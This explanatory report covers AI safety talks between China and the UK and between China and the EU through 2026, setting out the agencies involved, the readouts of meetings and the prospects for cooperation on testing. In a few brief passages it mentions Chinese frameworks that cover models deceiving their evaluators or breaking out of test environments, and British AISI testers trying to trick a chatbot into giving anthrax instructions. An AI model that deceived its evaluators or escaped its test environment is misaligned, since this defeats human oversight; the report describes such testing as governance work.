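# AI safety talks between China and the UK, and between China and the EU: what they covered and their prospects in 2026

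## What is a bilateral AI safety track, and which bodies take part?

A bilateral AI safety track is a recurring exchange between two governments, or between experts from two places, about the dangers of advanced AI and how to address them. China and the United Kingdom held their first official meeting of this kind in May 2025. China and the European Union discuss the subject mainly within a wider dialogue on digital policy. Scholars, company researchers and former officials also meet alongside both sets of government talks. The safety part of the agenda concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Topics include whether such a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, and whether people could still correct or stop it.

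### Who speaks for whom

Diplomats sort such meetings by who attends and in what capacity. In an official dialogue, or Track I, participants speak for their states and can in principle commit them, but they seldom do so during the meeting. An early meeting usually produces a readout, a non-binding summary that one government publishes. A joint statement goes further because it is a political promise, and so does a memorandum between two agencies, though both usually lack legal force. A treaty requires much more procedure. In the UK, Parliament can object before ratification, and in the EU the Council, where the member states sit, must authorise the negotiation and approve the result.

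Unofficial, or Track II, dialogues bring together experts who do not speak for their governments. These experts can draft text and try out ideas that officials would not yet risk, but they can make commitments only for themselves or their own institutions. In early 2026, for example, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI joined Tsinghua University, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups in hosting a Track II workshop on AI-driven crises alongside the Munich Security Conference, according to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

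A meeting where officials join the experts is called Track 1.5. The officials listen and may speak frankly, but what they say still binds no one. An evening session in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 fits this description. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), more than 70 people took part, including conference delegates from the UK and the Netherlands and science officials from foreign embassies.

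These categories fit China less well than Europe. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that Chinese academics are often the main channel for policy ideas and advise senior leaders, and that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials. A Tsinghua professor who takes part in Track II talks may well be reporting to the Chinese government, even though they can't make commitments on its behalf.

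### A ladder of cooperation

What two sides do together can be placed on six rungs, in rough order of how much each must reveal.

1. Exchange of views: each side explains its policies and worries.
2. Exchange of documents: each side hands over texts such as laws, risk frameworks or incident reports, and answers questions about them.
3. Exchange of test methods: the testing bodies share question sets, scoring rules or software, but no results.
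4. Parallel testing: each body applies an agreed method by itself, to models of its own choice, and the two compare findings.
5. Joint testing: two or more bodies test the same model by an agreed method and compare results. Since the model is the same, a gap between their scores must come from the testing.
6. Access to unreleased models: one side's testers examine the other side's model before the public can use it.

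The third rung is already delicate. A good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon contains hints about which steps are hard, and a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. The sixth rung differs because the model belongs to a company, so no government can simply offer it. According to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only body outside the United States to get early access to the Mythos models of the American developer Anthropic. That access depends on trust in AISI, which could hardly share it with a Chinese partner.

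Agreements between close allies give a sense of how much cooperation to expect. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026. The text, in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, provides for regular exchanges on evaluation methods, which is the third rung. The two governments agreed only to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, although they share intelligence and have worked together on AI safety since 2024. Both also belong to an international network of AI institutes that has run joint tests. By that standard, an exchange of test methods between China and Britain would be a substantial result.

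### One Chinese word for safety and security

In English, safety means protection against accidents and unintended harm, while security means protection against people who intend harm. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both, and translators render it in different ways. The newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* uses "Safety/Security" in the title of a translated report, and Singer and colleagues use the same double form. *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026), the official English text of an August 2026 speech by the AI coordinator of China's Foreign Ministry, switches between "secure and controllable", "safety and security" and "safe, secure and controllable".

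In Chinese policy, *anquan* also covers more than either English term, because it includes "content security", which means keeping a model's output within the limits the Party sets on public information. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require *anquan* assessments, which Singer and colleagues say deal mainly with politically sensitive content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

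Suppose negotiators agree to "recognise each other's AI safety evaluations". British officials might have in mind a test of whether a model helps people make bioweapons. The Chinese text would cover that, but it could equally cover a censorship test. Negotiators can avoid this ambiguity by naming the hazard (pathogen design, cyberattack, loss of control) instead of relying on the word "safety". Vague wording lets both sides sign something early, but a testing agreement needs a scope that both can apply.

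The UK founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The change can be lost in Chinese, where *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Governments can also use different names for the same dialogue. The US calls its new dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese spokesman quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

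### The Chinese side

China's Foreign Ministry leads in official talks. Its Coordinator for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, is also Director General of its Arms Control Department, which the ministry says handles disarmament, non-proliferation, export control and negotiating related treaties. A British or EU delegation is therefore likely to meet someone who knows notification schemes and verification well. Another official, Wang Lei, is coordinator for cyber and digital affairs, and it is less clear whether Sun or Wang is responsible for AI-enabled hacking. In his August speech, Sun also repeated China's position that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, so Beijing sees any bilateral track as a supplement.

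Other agencies join the talks because they hold the power over Chinese developers. At the May 2025 meeting with the UK, the Chinese delegation included the state planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to AI Safety in China.

The Cyberspace Administration is the most important of these bodies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It belongs to both the state and the Party. It also serves as the office of the Party's commission for cyberspace affairs, and China Media Project places it under the Central Propaganda Department. The analyst Poe Zhao described the binding rules in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express, September 2026). A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland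 China may have to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. No rule places an independent evaluator inside a laboratory while it develops a model.

The science ministry mostly handles research policy and ethics. In 2021 it published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control. The industry ministry is more involved with companies and testing. Both ministries worked with the Cyberspace Administration and the planning commission to draft rules that require AI developers to set up ethics review committees or hire outside ones. CSET translated the draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, and a final trial version followed in April 2026.

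The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, invites companies to register for its tests and has usually published the results without naming the companies. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark. AI Safety in China cautioned, however, that the test categories CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these additions.

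TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes most of China's AI safety standards. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third version, covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The framework is non-binding guidance, but it tends to indicate where standards and perhaps regulation will go next. On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety alone. Zhou Bowen chairs it, and the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry, among others. At the group's first meeting, Zhou proposed exploring international mutual recognition of test results.

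Zhou also directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. This makes the laboratory an unusually useful partner, because a method its researchers developed with foreigners would be easier to get into Chinese standards. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the laboratory's own framework for frontier risks and the evaluations it has run against that framework.

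The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the body most likely to be called China's "AI safety institute". Its founders launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* recorded that the summit's official list of side events described it as the Chinese equivalent of such an institute. That description overstates its role, and in Chinese it calls itself a network and puts "development" before "safety" in its name. It used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that it existed chiefly to represent China abroad and advise the government, and that it tested no models itself, although several members did. They also found that its leaders credibly claimed official support, but that the exact relationship was unclear.

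A year later little of this had changed. In July 2026 the Institute for AI International Governance, its host at Tsinghua, still described it as a collaborative network "representing China". The institute listed eight founders:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
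- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industrial-policy body under the industry ministry

The association said it would advance research on evaluation but announced no testing programme of its own. No confirmed figures for its staff or budget are public.

### The British side

The Foreign Office, led by Ed Miliband as Foreign Secretary since July 2026, conducts relations with Beijing. The technical knowledge is in the AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of an April 2023 taskforce and took its first name that November, after the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. Before the reorganisation of July 2026, the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American equivalent gets about an eighth as much funding, according to the Associated Press (2026).

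AISI studies misuse for cyberattacks, the strength of safeguards, and whether models might evade control. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a visit in May 2026 during which four AISI experts tried to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax, then turned to a custom algorithm when it refused. The institute is a research organisation, not a regulator, so it relies on companies agreeing to show it unreleased models. When it was renamed, it also gained a team on criminal misuse and closer ties to the Home Office, the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Those ties make it more useful to British ministers and presumably more careful about what it shares with Chinese visitors.

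The AI Security Institute (AISI) belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, dated 22 July, AISI and responsibility for AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, science and innovation policy to an enlarged business department, and online safety to the culture department. AISI's government web page now describes it as part of the Cabinet Office, so the move has taken effect.

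It is less clear who directs AI policy above AISI. Kanishka Narayan, the first minister of state solely for AI, attends Cabinet without being a full member and answers to more senior ministers in two departments. Narayan leads a new AI Taskforce that Patrick Vallance chairs. The taskforce reports to both Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, while Vallance reports to the prime minister. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* warns that this arrangement could produce overlapping centres of influence. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought the old department had made sense. The change has mixed effects on the China track, because AISI is nearer to the prime minister but a Chinese official who wants to discuss testing, research funding and online harms must now deal with three departments.

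### The European side

The European Commission, the EU's executive, represents the Union abroad in most matters outside foreign and security policy, and it conducts the digital dialogue with China. The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy and had more than 125 staff in 2025, by the Commission's count. The office has no separate legal personality, so the Commission or the Union would be the party to any agreement.

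Unlike AISI, the AI Office has legal powers over companies that provide AI models. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations, and the Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has also been able since 2 August 2026 to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules apply to Chinese companies that place models on the EU market, so the AI Office is primarily their supervisor and only secondarily a partner in dialogue.

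The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic corps, runs the delegation in Beijing and prepares positions on foreign and security policy, on which member states normally decide unanimously. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission therefore cannot negotiate freely on subjects such as AI in weapons. Member states can also act on their own. France has its own AI institute, a network somewhat like CnAISDA, and in June 2026 Germany and the UK signed a joint statement on advanced AI safety, which the AI Security Institute published.

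### Who is whose counterpart

| Task | China | UK | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading official talks | Foreign Ministry | Foreign Office | Commission on digital policy; External Action Service on security |
| Enforcing rules on AI developers | Cyberspace Administration | No single body | AI Office for general-purpose models |
| Testing frontier models | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and others | AISI | AI Office; some national institutes |
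| Representation among AI institutes | CnAISDA | AISI | AI Office |

CnAISDA is AISI's nominal Chinese counterpart, but several other Chinese bodies do similar work. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), written before CnAISDA existed, looked for Chinese bodies that did the same work as the British and American institutes. It recommended five, including CAICT for evaluations, TC260 for standards, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research and international cooperation. To discuss a test method, AISI would still do better to contact one of these bodies and use CnAISDA to make the contact official.

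The AI Office's closest Chinese counterpart is the Cyberspace Administration, because both can require developers to hand over internal records. Their purposes differ, however, since the Chinese regulator also polices political content. Commission officials would need the Cyberspace Administration to take part in talks comparing how the two sides supervise developers, but the laboratory in Shanghai would be a better partner for comparing tests.

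## What have China and the UK discussed so far?

China and the UK have held one confirmed government meeting devoted to AI, in Beijing on 20 May 2025. Otherwise, the official record mentions AI only in a line or two about wider talks between ministers. The two governments have also set up a forum on cyberattacks. Most of what is public about the AI meeting comes from China, and no British readout is known.

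### From Bletchley to a first dialogue

UK–China contacts on AI safety go back to the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak's government invited China, and some in his Conservative Party objected, including the former prime minister Liz Truss, who urged him to withdraw the invitation. When an MP asked the science department how it had assessed the effect on national security, its written answer, in UK Parliament's *China* (2023), described no assessment. The department argued that the government could not keep the public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". It also named specific dangers, including the misuse of frontier AI for biological or cyber attacks. Published accounts of later UK–China meetings are much vaguer about what was discussed.

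China sent a vice-minister and joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing the summit's declaration. According to Parallel Parliament's *China* (2025), the Foreign Office minister Catherine West told Parliament in March 2025 that British diplomats had kept up "regular contact with Chinese counterparts on AI safety issues" since Bletchley. She gave no dates or subjects, but her answer shows that the two foreign ministries were discussing safety before they had a formal dialogue.

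Chris Jones, the Foreign Office's director for technology, is the British official who appears most often in this record. He knew both the subject and the history when he dealt with China. CogX Festival's *Chris Jones* describes him as the prime minister's deputy representative for the Bletchley summit, with a degree in AI and robotics.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 wanted steadier relations with China. David Lammy, then Foreign Secretary, met Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing on 18 October 2024. Singer (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, urged Lammy to raise AI safety on the trip, but it is unconfirmed whether he did.

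Jones led a delegation to Tsinghua University's I-AIIG on 14 January 2025 for a lunch with Chinese researchers and officials. The mix of guests makes it a Track 1.5 meeting. According to the institute's summary, *UK-China Lunch Meeting on AI Governance at Tsinghua University's I-AIIG* (2025), the host, Xue Lan, called for common safety standards, and Jones argued for regulation that left room for both innovation and precaution. A Chinese company, RealAI, presented its tools for detecting deepfakes. The summary also covers ethics and privacy, but not dangerous capabilities in frontier models. The venue still mattered because I-AIIG hosts CnAISDA, which launched a month later.

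AI next came up at ministerial level on 13 February 2025, when Lammy received Wang in London for the tenth Strategic Dialogue, the regular meeting of the two foreign ministers. *China, UK strengthen ties on AI, climate and global issues* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, listed AI among the areas for closer cooperation, along with cybersecurity, climate change and financial services. The ministers also announced a series of visits and meetings on energy, science, education and trade. CGTN's account of these did not include an AI dialogue, so the governments either arranged the May meeting later or chose not to announce it.

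### The dialogue of 20 May 2025

Six days before the meeting, China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, spoke at a business forum. Xing (2025) reported in *Envoy calls for deeper sci-tech bonds with UK* that Zheng wanted more exchange on AI "without overstretching the concept of national security". Zheng also spoke of the need to test and assess AI risks, according to AI Safety in China.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a much more guarded readout of the dialogue itself, *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It has two paragraphs, and the first covers only who attended. Jones co-chaired with Sun Xiaobo, the head of the ministry's Arms Control Department. Sun brought officials from four Chinese agencies, including the planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration. Jones brought officials from the science department, the Cabinet Office,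 the Department for Business and Trade, and the embassy.

The planning commission and the British trade department were there for growth and investment, so the meeting was bound to cover more than safety. Neither list includes a police or intelligence body, although Britain's national security staff work in the Cabinet Office.

The second paragraph of the readout covers the substance, and there are three parts to it:

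- The officials exchanged views on the opportunities and challenges of AI and on their own policies.
- They supported further exchanges and "practical cooperation" towards the "sound, safe, and orderly development" of AI in both countries.
- They agreed to stay in contact on global AI governance, to carry out the Global Digital Compact and to help developing countries build their capacity.

The Global Digital Compact is a September 2024 United Nations agreement on digital technology. Its AI provisions include a scientific panel and a global dialogue among governments. Britain supports the compact too, but the emphasis on the UN and developing countries is characteristic of Chinese AI diplomacy, and a British author would probably have put something else first.

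The word "safe" is the text's only reference to safety, and it presumably translates *anquan*, which can mean both safety and security. The ministry did not mention frontier AI, biological or cyber misuse, loss of control, testing, AISI or any joint project. The readout records only an exchange of views, which is the most basic form of cooperation. The officials supported "continued exchanges" but announced no date for another round.

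The British side probably raised frontier risks. AI Safety in China suggested they might have been on the agenda, given how often British officials bring them up. West's answer to Parliament also supports this, because it would be odd for Jones to drop AI safety at the first formal meeting if diplomats had been discussing it regularly for over a year. How the Chinese officials responded is unknown.

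The UK seems not to have published a readout of the meeting. AI Safety in China noted its absence shortly afterwards, and none has come to light since. The other detailed account is also Chinese. *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development* (Sun Ye, 2025), written for CGTN, closely follows the ministry's text. Without a British readout, China's summary is the only official description of what the UK agreed to.

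On the same day, the British delegation met the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose founders include Alibaba, Tencent and China's national cyber emergency team. The talks were again about governance in general. China Daily (2025) reported that Jones set out British AI policy and expressed interest in taking part in the conference's events, while the hosts invited British officials and companies to their summit in Wuzhen. Attendees included Amit Thapar, who led international AI policy at the British science department, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has led the drafting of a proposed Chinese AI law.

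### Where AISI fits in

None of these accounts mentions AISI. Its staff could have attended the May dialogue, because AISI was then part of the science department and the readout names only the co-chairs. But there is no public evidence that AISI met a Chinese testing body as part of the official talks.

Ministers leave China out when they describe AISI's foreign partners. After a Lords debate in January 2025 on economic talks with China, the Treasury minister Spencer Livermore replied in writing to a peer's question about AI governance. He cited AISI's links with other safety institutes and its agreement with the American one, but mentioned no Chinese channel (Livermore, *FST letter on AI governance*, printed as 2024, evidently in error for 2025). On 22 January 2026, Lord Leong told the Lords that AISI works with "like-minded partners" through an international network on AI measurement and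 evaluation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). China was not among that network's founding members.

This division of labour is probably deliberate. Diplomats can talk to China about AI without exposing anything sensitive, but AISI could lose its access to unreleased American models if its contacts with China looked careless. As a result, the people who know how to test models take no visible part in the dialogue.

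### Starmer's visit and the Cyber Dialogue

China and the UK appear to have held no further AI dialogue after May 2025. A list of UK-related meetings from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covering August 2025 to February 2026, contains none. It does include two visits by Jonathan Powell, the British national security adviser, and a meeting between a Chinese department head and senior foreign diplomats. That meeting was at about the same level as the AI dialogue, so the list would probably have included a second round if one had taken place in those months.

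Keir Starmer met Xi Jinping in Beijing on 29 January 2026, and they agreed to build a long-term strategic partnership. The reported results were mostly commercial. China agreed to let Britons enter without visas and to halve its tariff on whisky, according to Reuters's *Xi tells UK's Burnham they have more common interests than differences* (2026). CFR's *China in Europe January 2026* (2026) adds that Starmer spoke of closer ties in health care and green technology. These accounts mention no agreement on AI, and whether the governments reached one is unconfirmed.

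Nine days earlier, Bloomberg Law's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026) had reported a development more relevant to AI safety. British and Chinese security officials had set up a forum called the Cyber Dialogue after a series of hacking accusations. Bloomberg's sources, who spoke anonymously because the governments had not made the agreement public, said officials could use it to discuss threats to each other's national security, talk privately about deterrence measures, and keep an incident from escalating.

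The Cyber Dialogue is a confidence-building measure, a limited step to reduce misunderstanding between states that do not trust each other. Unlike the AI dialogue, it has a narrow purpose and involves officials with security responsibilities. AI-enabled hacking would fit its remit. If an AI agent attacked a British hospital from servers in China, for instance, British officials could raise it more naturally here than at a meeting on AI policy. But Bloomberg did not report that AI is on the agenda, and neither government has published an account of a session. The forum shows that London and Beijing can set up a channel on a contentious subject when both see a use for it.

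### Was there a second AI dialogue in May 2026?

*China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), an item from the regulatory news service MLex, is dated 20 May 2026 and reports a meeting in Beijing "on Wednesday". It is more likely a misdated report of the 2025 meeting than a record of a second round. If the date is correct, the dialogue has become annual.

The date is the main evidence for a 2026 meeting, and the weekday matches, since 20 May was a Wednesday in 2026 and a Tuesday in 2025. A meeting exactly a year after the first is also plausible. The similarity to the 2025 readout is weaker evidence against it than it might seem, because ministries reuse their wording and Sun still headed the Arms Control Department in 2026. Relations were tense that month but not frozen. On 9 May the British government summoned the Chinese ambassador over convictions for assisting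 the Hong Kong authorities (FCDO, 2026), but the foreign ministers still met in early June.

But MLex's report matches the 2025 text in more than stock phrases. It lists the same two co-chairs, and the same four Chinese agencies and four British bodies in the same order. Its summary of the discussion also follows the 2025 text point by point. MLex gives Jones a different title from the one in the ministry's English readout, but Sun Ye had already used that title for CGTN in 2025, so it doesn't indicate a new meeting.

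The timing is odd too. MLex's timestamp corresponds to 12:37 in Beijing, which would mean the officials had finished, the ministry had published a statement and MLex had summarised it by lunchtime. In 2025 the ministry posted its English readout at 23:55. MLex took longer to cover the foreign ministers' meeting of 2 June 2026, dating that item 4 June (MLex, 2026). The June item also has a lower article number than the one dated 20 May. If MLex numbers its items in the order it files them, it filed the "May" item in June or later.

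A dating mistake at MLex would account for all of this. Someone may have found the 2025 statement around the time of the June visit, entered the right day with the wrong year, and taken the weekday from the 2026 calendar. This is a guess, but it would explain the "Wednesday", which is otherwise the best evidence for a real meeting.

Other records do not mention a 2026 round where one would expect them to. No Chinese Foreign Ministry page on such a round has been found, and neither government referred to one in its account of the June talks, two weeks after the supposed date. On 23 June a peer put it to the technology minister, Baroness Lloyd, that international agreements on AI depend on China's willingness to enter them. Her reply, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dealt with British AI capacity and did not address China, although a dialogue held the month before would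 have been an obvious example to cite.

Two further clues are weak. Sun attended a nuclear treaty conference in New York that ran until 22 May, but the speech in *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control* (Sun, 2026) dates from 29 April, and Sun could easily have flown home by 20 May. MLex also omits the title "Coordinator for AI Affairs", which the ministry used for Sun in *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press Conference* (2026), but that was in July, and it is unclear whether Sun held the title in May.

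The question remains open because nobody has publicly denied that a meeting took place. A dated page from the Chinese ministry or an answer from a British minister would settle it. Until one appears, it is safer to count one AI dialogue than two.

### Yvette Cooper's visit in June 2026

Yvette Cooper, Lammy's successor, met Vice President Han Zheng in China on 2 June 2026 and then held the eleventh Strategic Dialogue with Wang Yi. The next day she was in Shenzhen, where Huawei and Tencent are based.

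Both governments published accounts, so for once the two can be compared. China's Foreign Ministry published *Han Zheng Meets with UK Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper* (2026) and *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026). The UK government issued a press release, *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India to bolster UK security*. *Businesses welcome UK foreign secretary's south China visit* (Birbeck, 2026), a report on a state-run website, covers Shenzhen.

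| Occasion | AI in the Chinese account | AI in the British press release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Han Zheng, 2 June | Cooper named it as a field of shared interests | Not among the topics listed |
| Wang Yi, 2 June | Cooper offered deeper cooperation on it, in a list with trade, finance, energy and climate | Not among the topics listed |
| Shenzhen, 3 June | Cooper spoke of growing cooperation and the technology's potential | Cooper pressed for international standards and cooperation on AI safety and security |

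The Chinese accounts describe AI as an economic opportunity and do not mention safety. They attribute all the remarks about AI to Cooper and none to Wang. According to the ministry, Wang did ask Britain to "define security boundaries in a reasonable way", but this was a complaint about limits on Chinese companies.

The British press release presents AI as one of the trip's three main subjects, alongside the Strait of Hormuz and the war in Ukraine, but its list of topics from the Beijing talks includes Iran and Ebola and not AI. It mentions AI safety only in the passage on Shenzhen, where Cooper was mostly meeting companies and investors.

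Cooper told British reporters that she had raised AI safety with both Wang and Han, according to Newswav's *Yvette Cooper vows to continue raising Jimmy Lai case with Chinese government*. There is no particular reason to doubt her, although she was defending the trip against critics at home and had an interest in showing that she had raised difficult subjects. Her statement is the only direct evidence that a British minister raised AI safety with China's leaders in 2026. It doesn't show whether Wang or Han replied, and her own department left AI safety off its list, which suggests that the exchange was short.

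In Shenzhen she toured a laboratory of the Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Society and saw uses of AI in health care and power grids. Liu (2026), one of the institute's directors, wrote in *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first* that the discussion was a reminder that AI is more than a technological race, and that major economies need institutions and standards for it. However, the institute works on robots and applications and is not a founder of CnAISDA. Lloyd reported in *Cooper dismisses 'cancel culture' foreign policy on visit to China* that the Foreign Office delegation carried disposable phones throughout the trip because of concern about Chinese espionage.

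### After the change of government

Soon after Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, the Chinese embassy argued for continuing the talks. In a Guardian article on 30 July, Ambassador Zheng wrote that competing on AI in isolation was pointless. According to the summary in AInauten's *The future of AI hinges on openness and cooperation* (2026), Zheng acknowledged open questions about safety, accountability and human control. That goes further than the Chinese readouts of June, but the article, written for British readers, invites cooperation without setting an agenda for talks.

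Xi and Burnham spoke by telephone on 8 September, at Burnham's request, in their first publicly known conversation. According to Reuters, which compared the two governments' summaries, Xi called both countries "major technology powers" and proposed working together on technology, education, health care and finance. Downing Street listed domestic security, Ukraine, Hong Kong, human rights and consular cases, as well as economic cooperation. Neither side mentioned AI in the passages that Reuters quoted, and no date for another AI dialogue is public.

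## What have China and the EU discussed so far?

China and the EU have discussed AI mainly in their High-Level Digital Dialogue, which met in 2020 and 2023 and apparently has not met since. In 2026, AI came up mostly in talks about trade or jobs, and several member states discussed it with Beijing on their own.

### The digital dialogue of 2020 and 2023

Xi Jinping and the leaders of Germany and the EU agreed on the digital dialogue in September 2020, and the first round took place that month, according to *China and the European Union*, an official overview by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *Anti-scale regulations*, by the doctoral researchers Gómez-Hernández and García García, reports that both sides showed interest in working together on AI. The Chinese promises it describes, though, were about fair competition and intellectual property, which matter to European companies in China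 but have little to do with safety.

The dialogue then lapsed for three years, as did the ICT Dialogue, a lower-level one on information and communication technology that Commission officials had held with China since 2009. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced during a visit to Beijing in April 2023 that the high-level talks would restart, and the second round took place there that September.

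The co-chairs were Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing. They far outranked the department heads who would lead the UK–China dialogue in 2025, but they had much less time for AI because their agenda also included online platforms, data rules, research, flows of industrial data and the safety of products sold online. Relations were also poor. Von der Leyen had just announced an investigation into Chinese subsidies for electric cars, and Beijing had called the investigation protectionist (Wang, Woo and Shen, *China and EU hold talks on AI, cross-border data flow*).

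The European Commission said in its statement on the meeting that the two sides "exchanged views" about AI. Its officials explained the progress of the AI Act, then still a proposal, and stressed that the use of AI must respect human rights "in the light of recent UN reports". Jourová was blunter, saying in remarks reported by the Italian news agency ANSA that she had raised the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang, the western region where the Chinese state closely monitors Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities.

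Jourová also spoke of "the extreme risks posed by the exponential growth of AI" and said they required multilateral governance. This is the closest that EU–China talks have come to frontier safety on the public record. She may have raised these risks because the Bletchley Park summit was less than two months away. But ANSA did not specify which risks she meant, and the Commission left the phrase out of its statement. It is also unclear whether Zhang responded.

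Little has been published about what China said. The Commission said that China "shared updates on their policies and practices in the digital domain". China's rules on generative AI had taken effect the month before, so its officials probably explained them, though no account confirms this. Wang and colleagues, citing Chinese state media, reported only that Zhang welcomed foreign companies and that both sides favoured an open and non-discriminatory environment for the digital economy.

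The two sides agreed to contribute to the work on AI of the UN Secretary-General, who was about to appoint an AI advisory body. Jourová described their approaches as "far apart" but thought dialogue was still necessary given China's position in AI. Working through the UN was easy to agree on, and the Chinese readout of the 2025 meeting with Britain reported similar agreement.

The meeting's most concrete result was an action plan on unsafe products sold online. The Commission and China's customs administration promised to alert each other quickly to dangerous goods, hold regular workshops on law and practice, and train online sellers in EU safety rules. The plan covered a narrow subject, and each side had an agency with the power to act on it. AI had no such pair of agencies in 2023, because the AI Act was not yet law and the AI Office did not exist, but both are now in place.

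### Has there been a third round?

There is no record of a third round of the digital dialogue or of a separate EU–China dialogue on AI. The Chinese ministry's overview lists only the 2020 and 2023 rounds. Although its text seems to predate the July 2025 summit, Gómez-Hernández and García García also counted two rounds in late 2025. The 2023 meeting ended with a promise to resume the technical ICT Dialogue, but it is unconfirmed whether officials did so.

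The gap is therefore already longer than the one between the first two rounds. The Commission has kept similar talks going with other partners. It hosted the third round of its digital dialogue with Australia on 8 July 2026, with AI on the agenda, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). So a shortage of time or staff in Brussels probably doesn't fully explain the silence with China.

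### The July 2025 summit

António Costa, President of the European Council, and von der Leyen met Xi and Premier Li Qiang in Beijing on 24 July 2025. The EU's account of the meeting, *25th EU-China summit* (EEAS, 2025), does not mention AI. On digital matters, the EU complained about its companies' limited access to China, unclear Chinese rules on data, and malicious cyber activity from China.

The omission is notable because the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, including Chinese companies, were to start applying nine days later. The EU also listed areas where cooperation had advanced since the previous summit, including emissions trading, financial regulation and the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, but none of them were digital. The two sides issued a separate joint statement on climate change. The leaders may still have discussed AI, since the press release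 covers only what the EU chose to include, but they evidently agreed nothing on it that the EU wanted to announce.

At the summit, the leaders agreed on a stronger dialogue about export controls, which are government restrictions on sales of sensitive goods. This agreement bears on AI indirectly. Trade officials arranged a first meeting later that year, People's Daily reported in *China, EU agree to hold 'upgraded version' of export control dialogue mechanism*. Chinese limits on rare earths were alarming European industry at the time.

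### Trade talks in June and October 2026

In 2026, the export control dialogue became part of a larger channel, the Trade and Investment Consultations. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič and Commerce Minister Wang Wentao opened them in Brussels on 29 June and set up four groups of officials, on the balance of trade and investment, export controls, intellectual property and reform of the World Trade Organization. *EU and China launch trade consultations* (Torbidoni, 2026) quotes at length from their joint statement and Šefčovič's remarks afterwards, and AI appears in neither.

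The Chinese account does mention AI, but as something to trade. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026) said the two sides would expand cooperation in "emerging sectors", including AI and the green transition, as a way to balance trade by increasing it.

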